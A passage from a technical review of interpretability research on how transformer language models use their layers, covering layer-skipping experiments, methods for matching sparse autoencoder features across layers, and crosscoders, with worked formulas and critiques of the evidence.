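where $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$ on later tokens. The score is the average layer number, weighted by effect. It did not rise with the number of steps in MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop questions such as asking for the capital of the country where someone was born. Nor did it rise with the difficulty level of problems in MATH. The test used 20 examples for each level, so it could have missed a small trend.

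In a second test, the researchers replaced one token's vector at a given layer with an average, uninformative one and checked whether the answer changed. In an arithmetic problem, every number stayed important until about the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, whether the calculation needed it early or late. If the model worked through the steps in order, the numbers needed later should have stayed important in higher layers. The results for two-hop questions were less clear, but they also showed no sign of composition in the second half of the model.

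Finally, they asked whether a deeper model computes anything that a shallower one does not. They fitted a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. For example, layer 14 of the small model would correspond to about layer 24 of the large one. They concluded that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more, smaller steps.

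That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The comparison covers only one pair of models. The prediction error also depends mostly on whatever makes up most of the stream's length, so the larger model could compute something new in a few directions that add little to that length without affecting the match much. The maps do support comparing models by relative depth instead of by layer number, at least within one family.

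### Do harder problems use more layers?

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended these tests to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. One of their measures of effective depth is the layer at which additions switch from erasing to strengthening. This measure is unrelated to the CKA-based effective depth in the previous section. The switch came at 67–73% of total depth in the 32-billion-parameter models and mostly between 55% and 75% in smaller ones. Versions trained to write long chains of reasoning did not use more of their depth. A plausible explanation is that this training lets a model take more steps by writing more tokens, so each token needs no more layers.

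Hu and colleagues found little consistent evidence that the transition comes later on harder problems. In seven of the twelve models, it came later on GSM8K than on HellaSwag. But on AIME24, a far harder set of competition problems, it came later than on GSM8K in three models and earlier in four. They acknowledge that the measures are also unstable. In one small reasoning model, a measure based on intermediate predictions put the transition at layer 20 on HellaSwag, layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on AIME24.

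*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result on a more controlled task, which uses short family stories whose difficulty depends only on the number of relations to combine. If Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, working out that Elizabeth is Michael's daughter takes two hops. The stories had two to ten hops, and every answer was a single token, so the whole computation had to fit into one pass through the layers.

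In some of the larger pretrained models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers became readable several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Smaller models showed little difference, but they also solved few of the problems. In a second experiment, Curth and colleagues changed one relation in a story and then restored the original vector at that word, one layer at a time. In longer stories, restoring the vector stopped undoing the change at an earlier layer, because later tokens already contained information about the changed relation. The models thus generally used more layers to combine information across tokens when there was more to combine.

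Training affects whether harder problems also lead to more novel updates, meaning updates that point in new directions. When Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models further on the task, updates for longer chains overlapped less with the existing stream in almost all of them. Results were mixed among models without this training, and most families that showed a difference had more novel updates on the easier stories.

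Their training method also mattered. When they updated every weight, the models reached the answers to harder problems in later layers, but lost their general ability to predict text and did worse on stories longer than those in training. When they allowed only a small adjustment to the attention weights, the models kept most of their language ability (except for the smaller Pythia models) and handled longer stories, but reached answers at about the same depth for every difficulty. Curth and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose model can't spare many layers for one kind of reasoning because it needs them for everything else. Small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic also used more depth for later steps.

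So the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Transformers can learn to use more layers for harder problems, but after ordinary pretraining they seem to do this only modestly. Researchers can easily miss the effect if they average over many tokens or use tasks only loosely graded by difficulty.

Westerhoff and colleagues searched for a better sequence of layers for each question, skipping or repeating blocks of up to four layers and keeping any sequence that gave the right answer. Easier questions had shorter successful sequences, and harder ones needed more repeats. Keeping every success also keeps lucky guesses, which weakens this evidence. When a sequence had corrected a wrong answer, undoing a single skip or repeat usually made the answer wrong again. The researchers could not train a network to choose a better sequence for each new question.

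### Why a skippable layer may still be working

Suppose each of 30 layers adds the same useful signal of strength 1, plus its own independent noise with variance 1. The signals and the noise variances each add up to 30, so the noise variance relative to the squared signal is $30/30^2 = 1/30$. Only this ratio matters, because the model rescales the stream before predicting. Deleting one layer raises the ratio to $1/29$, an increase of 3.4% that would be too small to show up on most benchmarks, even though that layer contributed as much as any other. Deleting 15 layers doubles the ratio to $1/15$.

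Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, argue that most layers of language models work roughly like this. In Pythia-410M, the vectors for 99.6% of tokens turned by a similar, small angle at each middle layer. The rest, mostly for the first tokens of documents, stopped changing early. In deeper Pythia models, the steps were proportionally smaller. The researchers also used published results from about 200 training runs to estimate that the part of the prediction error that depends on depth is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, as expected from averaging.

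Small steps along one smooth path could produce the same scaling. Liu and colleagues prefer averaging partly because successive updates point in largely unrelated directions, though they concede that this evidence alone isn't conclusive. Averaging would also explain why late layers in Llama 3.1 affect the output but hardly affect each other.

The effect of skipping layers also depends on which ones are skipped together. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) tested LLaDA, a model that fills in masked tokens across a text instead of writing from left to right. With eight non-adjacent layers skipped, it kept 94% of its GSM8K score. When the eight could include adjacent layers, it kept only 40%. Averaging can't fully explain this, because if all layers were averaging the same estimate, skipping any eight should have about the same effect.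 More likely, neighbouring layers can make up for each other's absence, but not when a whole group is skipped.

Which layers are expendable also depends on the goal. Kim and colleagues (2026), cited in *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), found that the apparent redundancy in Llama and Qwen models changed substantially with the objective used to measure it.

*Self-repair*, in which the rest of the model seems to make up for a deleted part, is a further complication. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate, even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Some of this compensation comes from layer normalisation, because deleting a component usually reduces the stream's magnitude and the normalisation then scales up everything that remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair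 in Language Models* (2024) estimates that this rescaling offsets around 30% of an attention head's direct effect on average.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for the rest of the compensation than a backup that switches on when the original fails. Deleting a neuron also removes the opposition it triggers in later neurons. Suppose one neuron adds 5 to the model's preference for the correct answer, a later neuron responds by subtracting 2, and everything else adds 4, for a total of 7. Without the first neuron's signal, the later neuron subtracts nothing, so the total is 4. The preference drops by 3 rather than 5, and the later neuron seems to have compensated for the other 2, although it has only stopped subtracting.

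Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false questions in four models. In each model, one or two *core* neurons carried 53–57% of the preference for the right verdict. Instead of deleting the core signal, they varied its strength $\lambda$ from 1 (normal) through 0 (no difference between true and false) to $-1$ (the value for the opposite answer). A backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal falls below some threshold. A standing opponent should instead respond in proportion:

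$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma \lambda,$$

where $E$ is the later neuron's contribution to the right verdict, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and $\gamma$ is negative for an opponent. Straight lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two strengths in between well, explaining 65–91% of the variation, depending on the model. Of 81 neurons and similar directions downstream of the core, 52 opposed it and 16 reinforced it. These proportions may not be typical, because the researchers had selected directions that promote or suppress words related to truth.

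The core neurons in all four models, and the opponents that Ahmad and colleagues feature, are in the second half of the layers. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer there barely changes what later layers add. The two results are compatible because one neuron's output is a tiny part of what a layer adds. Two late layers can therefore look almost independent overall even if a few of their neurons interact strongly over a single concept, such as whether a statement is true.

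## Can one feature be followed from layer to layer?

Measurements of a whole layer can hide what happens to a single concept. SAEs split the residual stream into individual features, but researchers usually train a separate SAE at each layer. Each SAE numbers its latents arbitrarily, so latent 4,000 at layer 12 has no particular connection to latent 4,000 at layer 13. To follow a feature across layers, researchers have to decide which latent at the next layer, if any, represents the same feature. Estimates of how many features continue from one layer to the next range from almost none to more than 95%, even for the same model. Much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers define a match.

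### Three ways to match features

The simplest method matches each latent at one layer to the latent at the next layer whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity to its own. It uses only the weights of the two SAEs, so it needs no text. But it assumes that a concept keeps its direction between layers, so it would miss every concept if a layer rotated the whole residual stream.

Researchers can also match features by co-activation. They run the same text through the model, record how active each latent is at each token, and pair latents from different layers whose activations rise and fall together. This doesn't assume that a feature keeps the same direction from layer to layer, so a rotation between layers doesn't affect the matching. But the method needs a lot of text, and it can pair features that stand for different things. For example, a feature for Spanish text and a feature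 for the word "Madrid" would often be active together.

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, introduced a third method, SAE Match, which gives every latent its own exclusive partner. Let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the decoder directions at the two layers. SAE Match looks for the permutation $\pi$ with the smallest total mismatch:

$$\sum_i \lVert a_i - b_{\pi(i)} \rVert^2 = \sum_i \lVert a_i \rVert^2 + \sum_j \lVert b_j \rVert^2 - 2 \sum_i a_i \cdot b_{\pi(i)}.$$

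The first two sums are the same for every permutation, so the best one has the largest total dot product. For directions of length 1, that is the largest total cosine. (The full method also compares the encoder weights, but the decoder directions alone work about as well.)

An exclusive partner is not always the closest one. Take two latents at each layer with these cosines:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
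| $a_1$ | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| $a_2$ | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Simple cosine matching assigns both $a_1$ and $a_2$ to $b_1$. Under a permutation, pairing $a_1$ with $b_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_2$ gives a total similarity of $0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0$, while the opposite pairing gives $0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4$. The second total is higher, so $a_1$ loses its closest match. A permutation also can't represent two features merging into one, and it gives a partner to features that have disappeared.

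SAE Match also adjusts for differences in scale between layers. In the SAEs that Balagansky and colleagues used, each latent has a threshold $\theta$ and stays at zero until its input exceeds $\theta$. The average threshold grows with depth because the vectors in the residual stream get longer. They multiply each latent's decoder direction by its threshold and divide its encoder weights by the same number, a step they call *folding*, which leaves the SAE's output unchanged. Two latents with the same direction but thresholds of 2 and 6 have a distance of 0 before folding and 4 after it, so the method now compares size as well as direction. With folding, matched latents were closer in meaning and more often active together.

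### How close is a match by chance?

A search always returns a best match, so researchers need to know how good the best match between unrelated features would be. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.036, so a random pair is nearly at right angles.

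The best of many random pairs is much closer. For $N$ candidates, the highest cosine is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 10.1}{768}} \approx 0.16$$

with $N = 24{,}576$, a common number of latents for this model. The formula slightly overestimates, and the true average is about 0.15. Every feature would therefore have a "match" at around 0.15 even if the two dictionaries had nothing in common.

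The baseline also depends on the model. Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer model from Google, has 2,304 dimensions, and its most widely used SAEs have 16,384 latents per layer. The best random match has a cosine of only about 0.08, so a pair that passes the same threshold is less likely to be a chance match in Gemma than in GPT-2 Small.

### What SAE Match found in Gemma 2

Balagansky and colleagues tested their matches on Gemma 2 2B by asking a language model whether the descriptions of two matched features meant the same thing. The descriptions were automatically written and came from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features. In the early layers, almost no pairs had descriptions with the same meaning, but the number began to rise after layer 10. For features starting at layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity to their matches at later layers declined gradually but remained substantial for about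 five layers.

Early features may last beyond one layer despite the early matching failures. Balagansky and colleagues mainly attribute these failures to differences in how many latents are active for each token in the early SAEs: 141 at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4. An SAE that splits a vector into 141 pieces will tend to find different pieces from one that splits it into 59. Choosing SAEs with more similar counts improved the matching, but differing counts can't be the whole explanation, because same-meaning matches were still rare from layer 5 to layer 9, where the counts are nearly constant at 68 to 73. The researchers also suggest that early features more often mix several meanings, which a short description captures poorly. Matched early latents were sometimes active together even though their descriptions rarely agreed.

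They also used the matches to replace a layer. They encoded the stream with one layer's SAE, relabelled the latents with the permutation, and decoded them with the next layer's SAE, skipping the computation in between. From layer 10 onwards, this did little harm to the model's predictions. But passing on the earlier SAE's reconstruction without any matching worked about as well in those layers and better in the early ones. Skipping most single layers does little harm, so this test is only weak evidence that the matches are right.

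### Feature-flow graphs

In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) drop the requirement that features match one-to-one and look for where each feature came from. For each feature in the residual stream after a layer, they find the feature's highest cosine similarity with any feature in each of three places: the residual stream before that layer ($s_R$), the attention output ($s_A$) and the MLP output ($s_M$). They then label the feature based on the pattern of the three scores.

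| Match in the earlier stream | Match in the attention or MLP output | Label |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried over |
| High | High | Transformed |
| Low | High | New |
| Low | Low | Unexplained |

Repeating this at every layer and linking the matches produces a *flow graph*, which traces one feature through the model. One of the researchers' graphs starts from a particle-physics feature at layer 24 and runs back to early features about experiments and abstract physics. At layer 7, the feature on this path has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with an MLP feature about datasets and measurements, but only 0.30 with a feature about dark matter in the earlier stream. The researchers call the layer 7 feature "transformed" because its meaning appears to combine the two, although its scores seem to fit "new". The thresholds for "high" and "low" similarity differ from layer to layer, so the labels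 involve some judgement.

To check the labels, Laptev and colleagues grouped features by which of their three matches were active at the same token. The cosine scores usually differed between groups as expected. In Gemma 2 2B, the share of features with an active match only in the MLP output fell after layer 18, while the share with one only in the earlier stream rose, which suggests that late layers create fewer new features. But the largest group overall had no active match. Features also moved between groups from token to token. A graph built from weights therefore shows where a feature could come from, but on a particular text it may come from somewhere else.

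A stronger test is to remove a feature's ancestor, its closest match earlier in the model. This switched the feature off much more often than removing a random choice from its five closest matches, so the exact match matters. If a feature had active matches in more than one place, switching it off usually required removing all of them, and many features stayed on even then.

Chaining matches from layer to layer can connect directions that a direct comparison would probably miss. If each link has a cosine of 0.9 and each layer's change is unrelated to the previous ones, the cosines multiply, so after ten layers the first and last directions have a cosine of only $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. But the chain can just as easily move from one concept to another, even when every link is strong.

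A feature for mentions of London shows why tracing features across layers can still be useful. Other researchers had found that strongly amplifying this feature at layer 12 made Gemma write about fashion and design, which the feature's description doesn't predict. In its flow graph, the features from earlier layers concern fashion, which may explain the side effect. However, this is a single example, and the researchers who made the graph already knew about the effect they were explaining.

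They then used the graphs to steer Gemma. To suppress the theme of physics, they began with ten related features, added relevant ancestors and descendants from the graphs, and had Gemma complete a sentence about the biggest problem in theoretical physics. Another language model rated each text for topic and coherence. Suppressing features across many layers worked better than suppressing only the original ten, and depended less on the chosen strength. When they amplified themes such as weddings or religion, steering at many layers usually made the theme stronger but could make the text less coherent.

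Laptev and colleagues suggest that several small changes disturb the residual stream less than one large change. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't show that the graphs followed the same feature from layer to layer. Steering more physics-related features at more layers might help even if each one stood for something slightly different.

### The break after the first layer

The clearest break between two layers is at the bottom of the stack. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted a feature as continuing if any feature at the next layer had a cosine similarity of at least 0.3 with it.

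| Transition | No close match, GPT-2 Small | No close match, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 to 1 | 86.8% | 82.8% |
| Layer 1 to 2 | 16.0% | 51.9% |
| Later layers | 30–40% | Under 5% |

In GPT-2 Small, only about one feature in eight continues from layer 0 to layer 1, while 60–70% continue across later transitions. In Gemma, this early change takes two layers, after which almost every feature has a match.

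Cho and colleagues connect the break to features that respond to only one word and its variants, such as "triangle" and "triangles". In GPT-2 Small, 91% of these single-token features are at layer 0. The researchers propose that layer 0 encodes which token is present and that attention then brings in the context. This would fit Lad and colleagues' finding that removing a layer usually does a model little harm, unless it is the first layer. The single-token features kept their directions better across the break than other features did. But Gemma's single-token features are spread over many more layers, so a break can't require them to be concentrated at layer 0.

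Cho and colleagues justify the threshold of 0.3 by noting that it is three times the average similarity of a random pair. A better comparison is with the best random match, which is about 0.15 in GPT-2 Small and 0.08 in Gemma, and the threshold is well above both. However, real features are not spread evenly in all directions. Single-token features at layer 0 of GPT-2 Small have an average cosine similarity of 0.10 with each other. If unrelated features at different layers were as similar on average, the best random match would rise to about 0.25, and some of the matches just above 0.3 could be accidental.

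A second measure also shows the break between layers 0 and 1, but it complicates the picture for later layers. Cho and colleagues took the 50 main directions of each layer's dictionary and measured how well they line up with those of the next layer, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for identical. Layers 0 and 1 of GPT-2 Small score 0.26, barely above the 0.22 or so expected for two random 50-dimensional subspaces. From layer 1 onwards, the scores are above 0.9.

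Gemma starts at 0.23 and averages 0.51 from layer 5 onwards. Its later layers change more than those of GPT-2 Small by this measure, but less by the count of matched features. One possible reason is that 50 directions cover a small part of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, and many features may continue outside them.

### One SAE for every layer

Researchers can also avoid matching features between layers. Crosscoders do this by learning features for several layers jointly. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, used a simpler method. They trained one ordinary SAE on vectors from all layers, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. Each latent therefore has the same decoder direction at every layer, and researchers can see directly at which layers it is active. The study mainly used Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

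They expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on in later layers, because the residual stream preserves what earlier layers wrote. Over millions of tokens, most latents were indeed active at several layers. For a given token, though, a latent was often active at only one layer, and that layer differed between tokens.

They measured this with the variance of the layer at which a latent is active, weighted by its activation. If a latent is active only at layer 3 for one token and, equally strongly, only at layer 9 for another, the variance is 0 for each token and 9 for the two together, so the ratio of single-token to pooled variance is 0. If it is equally active at every layer from 3 to 9 for both tokens, the variance is 4 for each token and 4 for the two together, so the ratio is 1. In the trained SAEs, the ratio was roughly 0.01 to 0.1, much closer to the first case.

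One explanation is that the concept drifts to a new direction at the next layer, so the old latent switches off and another switches on. To test this, Lawson and colleagues first passed each layer's vectors through the tuned lens, a learned correction that translates them towards the form they take at the last layer. If the layers had differed only by such a translation, latents should have stayed active across many more layers. For single tokens, their activity did spread over somewhat more layers, but pooled over all tokens it became more concentrated, and the overall pattern remained.

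The tuned lens is an imperfect correction because it is trained to predict the model's output. It may leave a concept misaligned if that concept has little effect on the next token. The result therefore weakens the explanation that all layers use the same features in different bases, but it does not rule out that individual concepts drift.

Lawson and colleagues also checked whether the SAE had learned near-copies of the same latent for different layers. They found few pairs of latents with very similar directions, so the SAE had not learned many such near-copies. But this check would not detect copies of a concept whose direction changed a lot between layers.

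The SAE's design probably contributes too. It keeps only the 32 strongest latents for each vector and sets the rest to zero. If a layer adds several strong new features, an old one can drop out of the top 32 even though the stream still contains it. A latent switching off is therefore weaker evidence that a concept has been lost than a linear probe failing.

### Why the same model gives opposite answers

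For Gemma 2 2B, Cho and colleagues find that more than 95% of features continue after the first two transitions. But Balagansky and colleagues find almost no matches with the same meaning before layer 10. Both used Gemma Scope SAEs, so the model and the type of SAE can't explain the difference.

Whether a feature can be followed from one layer to the next depends on the test used. Cho and colleagues count two features as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.3, which allows an angle of up to about 73 degrees between them, and they let several features share one match. Balagansky and colleagues require each feature to have its own match, with a written description that means the same thing. A feature can therefore easily pass the first test and fail the second.

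Matching features by direction and by co-activation can give results that differ just as sharply. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, studied Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Only 2–3% of features had a match at the next layer when compared by decoder direction. But at least 97% had a partner five or six layers away that was active at the same positions more than eight times as often as expected by chance.

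Neither figure measures how many concepts survive. The low one assumes that directions stay fixed. The high one counts any feature with at least one strong partner among thousands of candidates, so it may be too high. Some of the strongest links also join different concepts. One links a feature for autophagy, the process by which cells recycle their parts, to a feature for a cell-growth pathway that regulates it. Features can be linked because one helps the model compute the other.

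### Two SAEs for the same layer also differ

A feature may have no match in another layer because of how the SAEs were trained, rather than because of the model. SAE training starts from random weights, and a different random seed leads to different features. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that many features have no close counterpart in a second SAE trained on the same data.

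Li compared five SAEs trained from different seeds in each of three image-model settings. Li counted a match as strong if the cosine similarity was above 0.7 for both the decoder directions and the encoder directions. The share of matches that were strong was 20%, 52% and 79% in the three settings. The SAEs with the most latents active at once had the fewest strong matches. Each comparison was within a single layer, so concepts drifting between layers can't explain the weaker matches.

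A study of drift therefore needs a same-layer baseline. If 80% of features match between two seeds at layer 5, and 65% match between layers 5 and 6, only the 15-percentage-point difference is evidence that the model changed something. The figure of 60–70% for features that continue between later layers of GPT-2 Small may be an underestimate of how stable the model's own features are.

However, random seeds are a poor explanation for the break after layer 0. The SAEs for layers 1 and 2 of GPT-2 Small were also trained separately, yet 84% of features match between them. Random differences in training would have to be much larger at layer 0 than at layer 1 to leave 86.8% of features unmatched.

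### Matching by direction and matching by effect

Two features with closely matching directions can still do different things. Li paired the features of two SAEs by decoder direction, removed each feature of a pair in turn, and compared the resulting changes in the image model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. In the three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. In the 12% setting, 208 of the 512 strong matches failed.

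A short formula shows how this can happen. At the layer where the researcher removes the features, the squared difference between the two removals, relative to the first, is

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho.$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the decoder directions, $\rho$ measures how well the two activation patterns agree across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the directions are identical and the strengths are equal, but $\rho$ is only 0.5, the error is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, the same as if nothing were removed ($r = 0$). Li's limit is 0.25, which at equal strengths requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.875.

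Direction is still informative if the standard is high enough. Li could predict the outcome for more than 96% of pairs by requiring a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71. That is far stricter than the thresholds used to follow features between layers:

| Decoder cosine | Angle | Squared length in common | What it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 81° | 2% | Best random match in GPT-2 Small |
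| 0.30 | 73° | 9% | A close match in the layer 0 to 1 comparison |
| 0.50 | 60° | 25% | The cut-off for flow graphs used to amplify a theme |
| 0.96 | 16° | 92% | Part of Li's rule for predicting the same effect |

Using the formula above to compare what the two features add at the layer itself predicted the outcome even better. It was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first set of test images. In one exception, the two removals had similar effects at the layer (an error of 0.18) but not at the output (0.45), and this mismatch appeared again on a new set of images. The later layers must have amplified a small difference.

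Li's experiments don't test language models or matches between layers, but Cho and colleagues found a related problem in Gemma 2 2B. They compared features for the same token in two SAEs trained by different methods. The two features affected about the same number of later layers for 93% of code and maths tokens, but for only 29% of function words such as "the". At layer 22, both SAEs had a feature for the token "al", as in "et al.". Removing the feature lowered the model's score for that token by 0.38 with one SAE and by 2.72 with the other.

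## What do crosscoders show about features that span several layers?

Matching features between separate SAEs is unreliable partly because each SAE divides its layer's activations into features differently. A *crosscoder* avoids the matching step by learning a single dictionary for several layers. Each latent has one activation per token but a separate decoder direction at every layer, so a concept can change direction between layers and still be represented by the same latent.

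### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method in a preliminary research note from Anthropic. A crosscoder first combines the residual stream from all the layers into one list of latent activations $z$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l E_l h_l + b\Big).$$

It then reconstructs every layer from that same list:

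$$\hat h_l = \sum_i z_i\, d_{l,i} + b_l.$$

Here $E_l$ holds the encoder weights for layer $l$, $d_{l,i}$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$ at that layer, and $b$ and $b_l$ are constants. The length of $d_{l,i}$, the *decoder norm*, measures how much the latent adds to the reconstruction of layer $l$ when it is active. Training minimises

$$\sum_l \lVert h_l - \hat h_l \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \sum_l \lVert d_{l,i} \rVert.$$

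The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second keeps the number of active latents low, and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters.

The second term adds up a latent's decoder norms, which may look like an odd choice. The obvious alternative is to join the latent's decoder directions into one long vector and penalise the length of that. Suppose a latent has decoder norms of 0.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4 at four layers. The two penalties, per unit of activation, are

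$$0.2 + 1.0 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.4$$

and

$$\sqrt{0.2^2 + 1.0^2 + 0.8^2 + 0.4^2} = \sqrt{1.84} \approx 1.36.$$

Four separate SAEs, each with its own latent for this concept, would also have a total penalty of 2.4. So with the sum, merging the four latents into one doesn't reduce a crosscoder's penalty, and its loss is comparable with that of ordinary SAEs. Using the length of the long vector instead reduces the penalty by 43%. It also adds very little penalty when a latent spreads faintly to extra layers. The layer with norm 0.2 adds 0.2 to the sum but only 0.015 to the length of the long vector. Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments. They suggest the long vector only when nobody needs to find layer-specific features or compare losses with separate SAEs.

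A crosscoder counts two directions at different layers as the same feature if they are active on the same inputs. Lawson and colleagues' multi-layer SAE instead required the same direction, so it would have missed any feature that drifts. The crosscoder's definition has the same weakness as matching by co-activation: one latent can represent two different concepts that always occur together, and the change of concept will look like a change of direction. (The same definition lets researchers compare two models, by treating them like two layers.)

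### Persistence and cross-layer superposition

Lindsey and colleagues give two reasons why a feature might span several layers. One is persistence, in which a layer writes the feature to the residual stream and the stream carries it to later layers. In their hypothetical example, features 1 and 2 are present at five successive layers, and the model combines them into feature 3, which is present at the last three. Separate SAEs for each layer need 13 latents to describe this ($5 + 5 + 3$), and most of the causal links between those latents only connect a feature at one layer to the same feature at the next. An ideal crosscoder needs three latents, one for each feature.

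The other reason is *cross-layer superposition*. Superposition is the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each feature. In the cross-layer version, those neurons are in different layers. Suppose the MLP block at layer 10 writes a feature with strength 0.6 and the block at layer 11 adds another 0.4, both using inputs that were already in the residual stream before layer 10. Layer 11 doesn't depend on layer 10's result, so the blocks behave like two halves of one wider block. Lindsey and colleagues think this could be quite natural when a model has more layers than a computation has steps.

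Decoder norms don't show whether two layers write a feature independently or the later layer amplifies what the earlier one wrote. If layer 10 writes the feature at strength 0.6 and layer 11 adds 0.4, the feature's strength in the residual stream goes from 0 to 0.6 to 1 in either case. To find out which is happening, a researcher would have to remove what layer 10 wrote and check whether layer 11 still adds 0.4.

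### One dictionary for 18 layers

Lindsey and colleagues trained one crosscoder on the residual stream at every layer of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs to see how much structure the layers share. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss. It could use one latent for a feature that spans several layers, instead of one per layer, which left more latents for other features.

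Crosscoders need fewer latents than separate SAEs, but they do not take less compute to train. Each crosscoder latent has weights at all 18 layers, so training a crosscoder with 10,000 latents takes as much compute as training 18 SAEs with 10,000 latents each. At large budgets, crosscoders needed about twice as much compute as separate SAEs to reach the same loss. Their clearest advantage was that they described the whole model with far fewer active latents at the same reconstruction error.

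Lindsey and colleagues then looked at the decoder norms of 50 randomly chosen latents. For most latents, the norm peaked at one layer and fell on both sides, sometimes suddenly but often gradually. Many had substantial norms at most or all layers. Another experiment also suggests that features have no typical span. When the researchers restricted each latent to a window of neighbouring layers, performance improved fairly steadily as the window grew from one layer to all 18, without levelling off.

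A latent's decoder directions were much more similar across layers than chance would predict, but they drifted substantially, even between layers where the latent stayed strong. Some latents kept a stable direction for as long as they had an appreciable norm, while others were present throughout the model but changed direction rapidly from layer to layer. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the residual stream doesn't simply relay these features unchanged.

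### Old, shared and newly computed features

Part of the drift seems to come from the MLP blocks. In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the stream just before an MLP block and on the block's output. Its latents could read only from the stream but had to reconstruct both. A latent's share of decoder norm in the output,

$$\frac{\lVert d_{\text{output}} \rVert}{\lVert d_{\text{before}} \rVert + \lVert d_{\text{output}} \rVert},$$

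then indicates what the block does with the feature. The shares fell into three clear clusters:

| Share in the MLP output | Type of feature |
|---|---|
| Near 0 | Old: in the stream, but the block does not write it |
| In between | Shared: in the stream, and the block writes it again |
| Near 1 | Newly computed by the block |

The shared features matter most for drift. Lindsey and colleagues took features with a share between 0.3 and 0.7 and compared their directions before the block and in its output. The two directions were only somewhat similar on average, and the similarity varied widely. An MLP block apparently passes on many features without transforming them much, but writes them in a different direction.

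Adding such a copy is enough to rotate a feature's direction. If the stream holds a feature along $d$ with strength 1, and the block writes it with strength 0.8 along a direction $e$ at right angles to $d$, the stream then holds $d + 0.8e$. The cosine similarity between this vector and $d$ is $1/\sqrt{1.64} \approx 0.78$, which is a rotation of 39 degrees. The component along $d$ is unchanged, so a probe along $d$ still works. Drift in a decoder direction therefore doesn't by itself mean that an older probe will fail.

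Because the latents read only from the stream, researchers can also trace how the block computes a new feature. They take the dot product of the new feature's encoder direction with each older feature's decoder direction, then multiply by the older feature's activation. Lindsey and colleagues report that new features were often more abstract than their strongest inputs, though they describe this pattern as anecdotal. For example, one new feature responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", while its inputs each responded to particular words of that kind in particular contexts.

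### How many layers does a latent depend on?

In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) challenged the idea that a broad spread of decoder norms suggests a crosscoder has found features that span many layers. They point out that decoder norms describe what a latent contributes to the reconstruction, and they measured what it reads from its input.

They compare two scores. *Norm coherence* is the sum of a latent's decoder norms divided by the largest one. It is 1 if a single layer has all the norm and equals the number of layers if all the norms are the same. For the norms 0.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4 it is 2.4. *Functional coherence* applies the same formula to a different quantity. For each layer, the researchers set that layer's input to the crosscoder to zero and measure the average relative change $S_l$ in the latent's activation:

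$$c = \frac{\sum_l S_l}{\max_l S_l}.$$

Suppose a latent has equal decoder norms at eight layers, and that zeroing one layer's input changes the latent's activation by 80%, zeroing another's changes it by 50%, and zeroing any of the other six changes it by 5%. The latent's norm coherence is 8, but its functional coherence is only $1.6/0.8 = 2$.

Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders on eight adjacent middle layers of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. In Pythia-410M, the model for which they show full distributions, average norm coherence was above 7 and average functional coherence was about 2. The latents wrote to nearly all eight layers but depended mainly on one or two.

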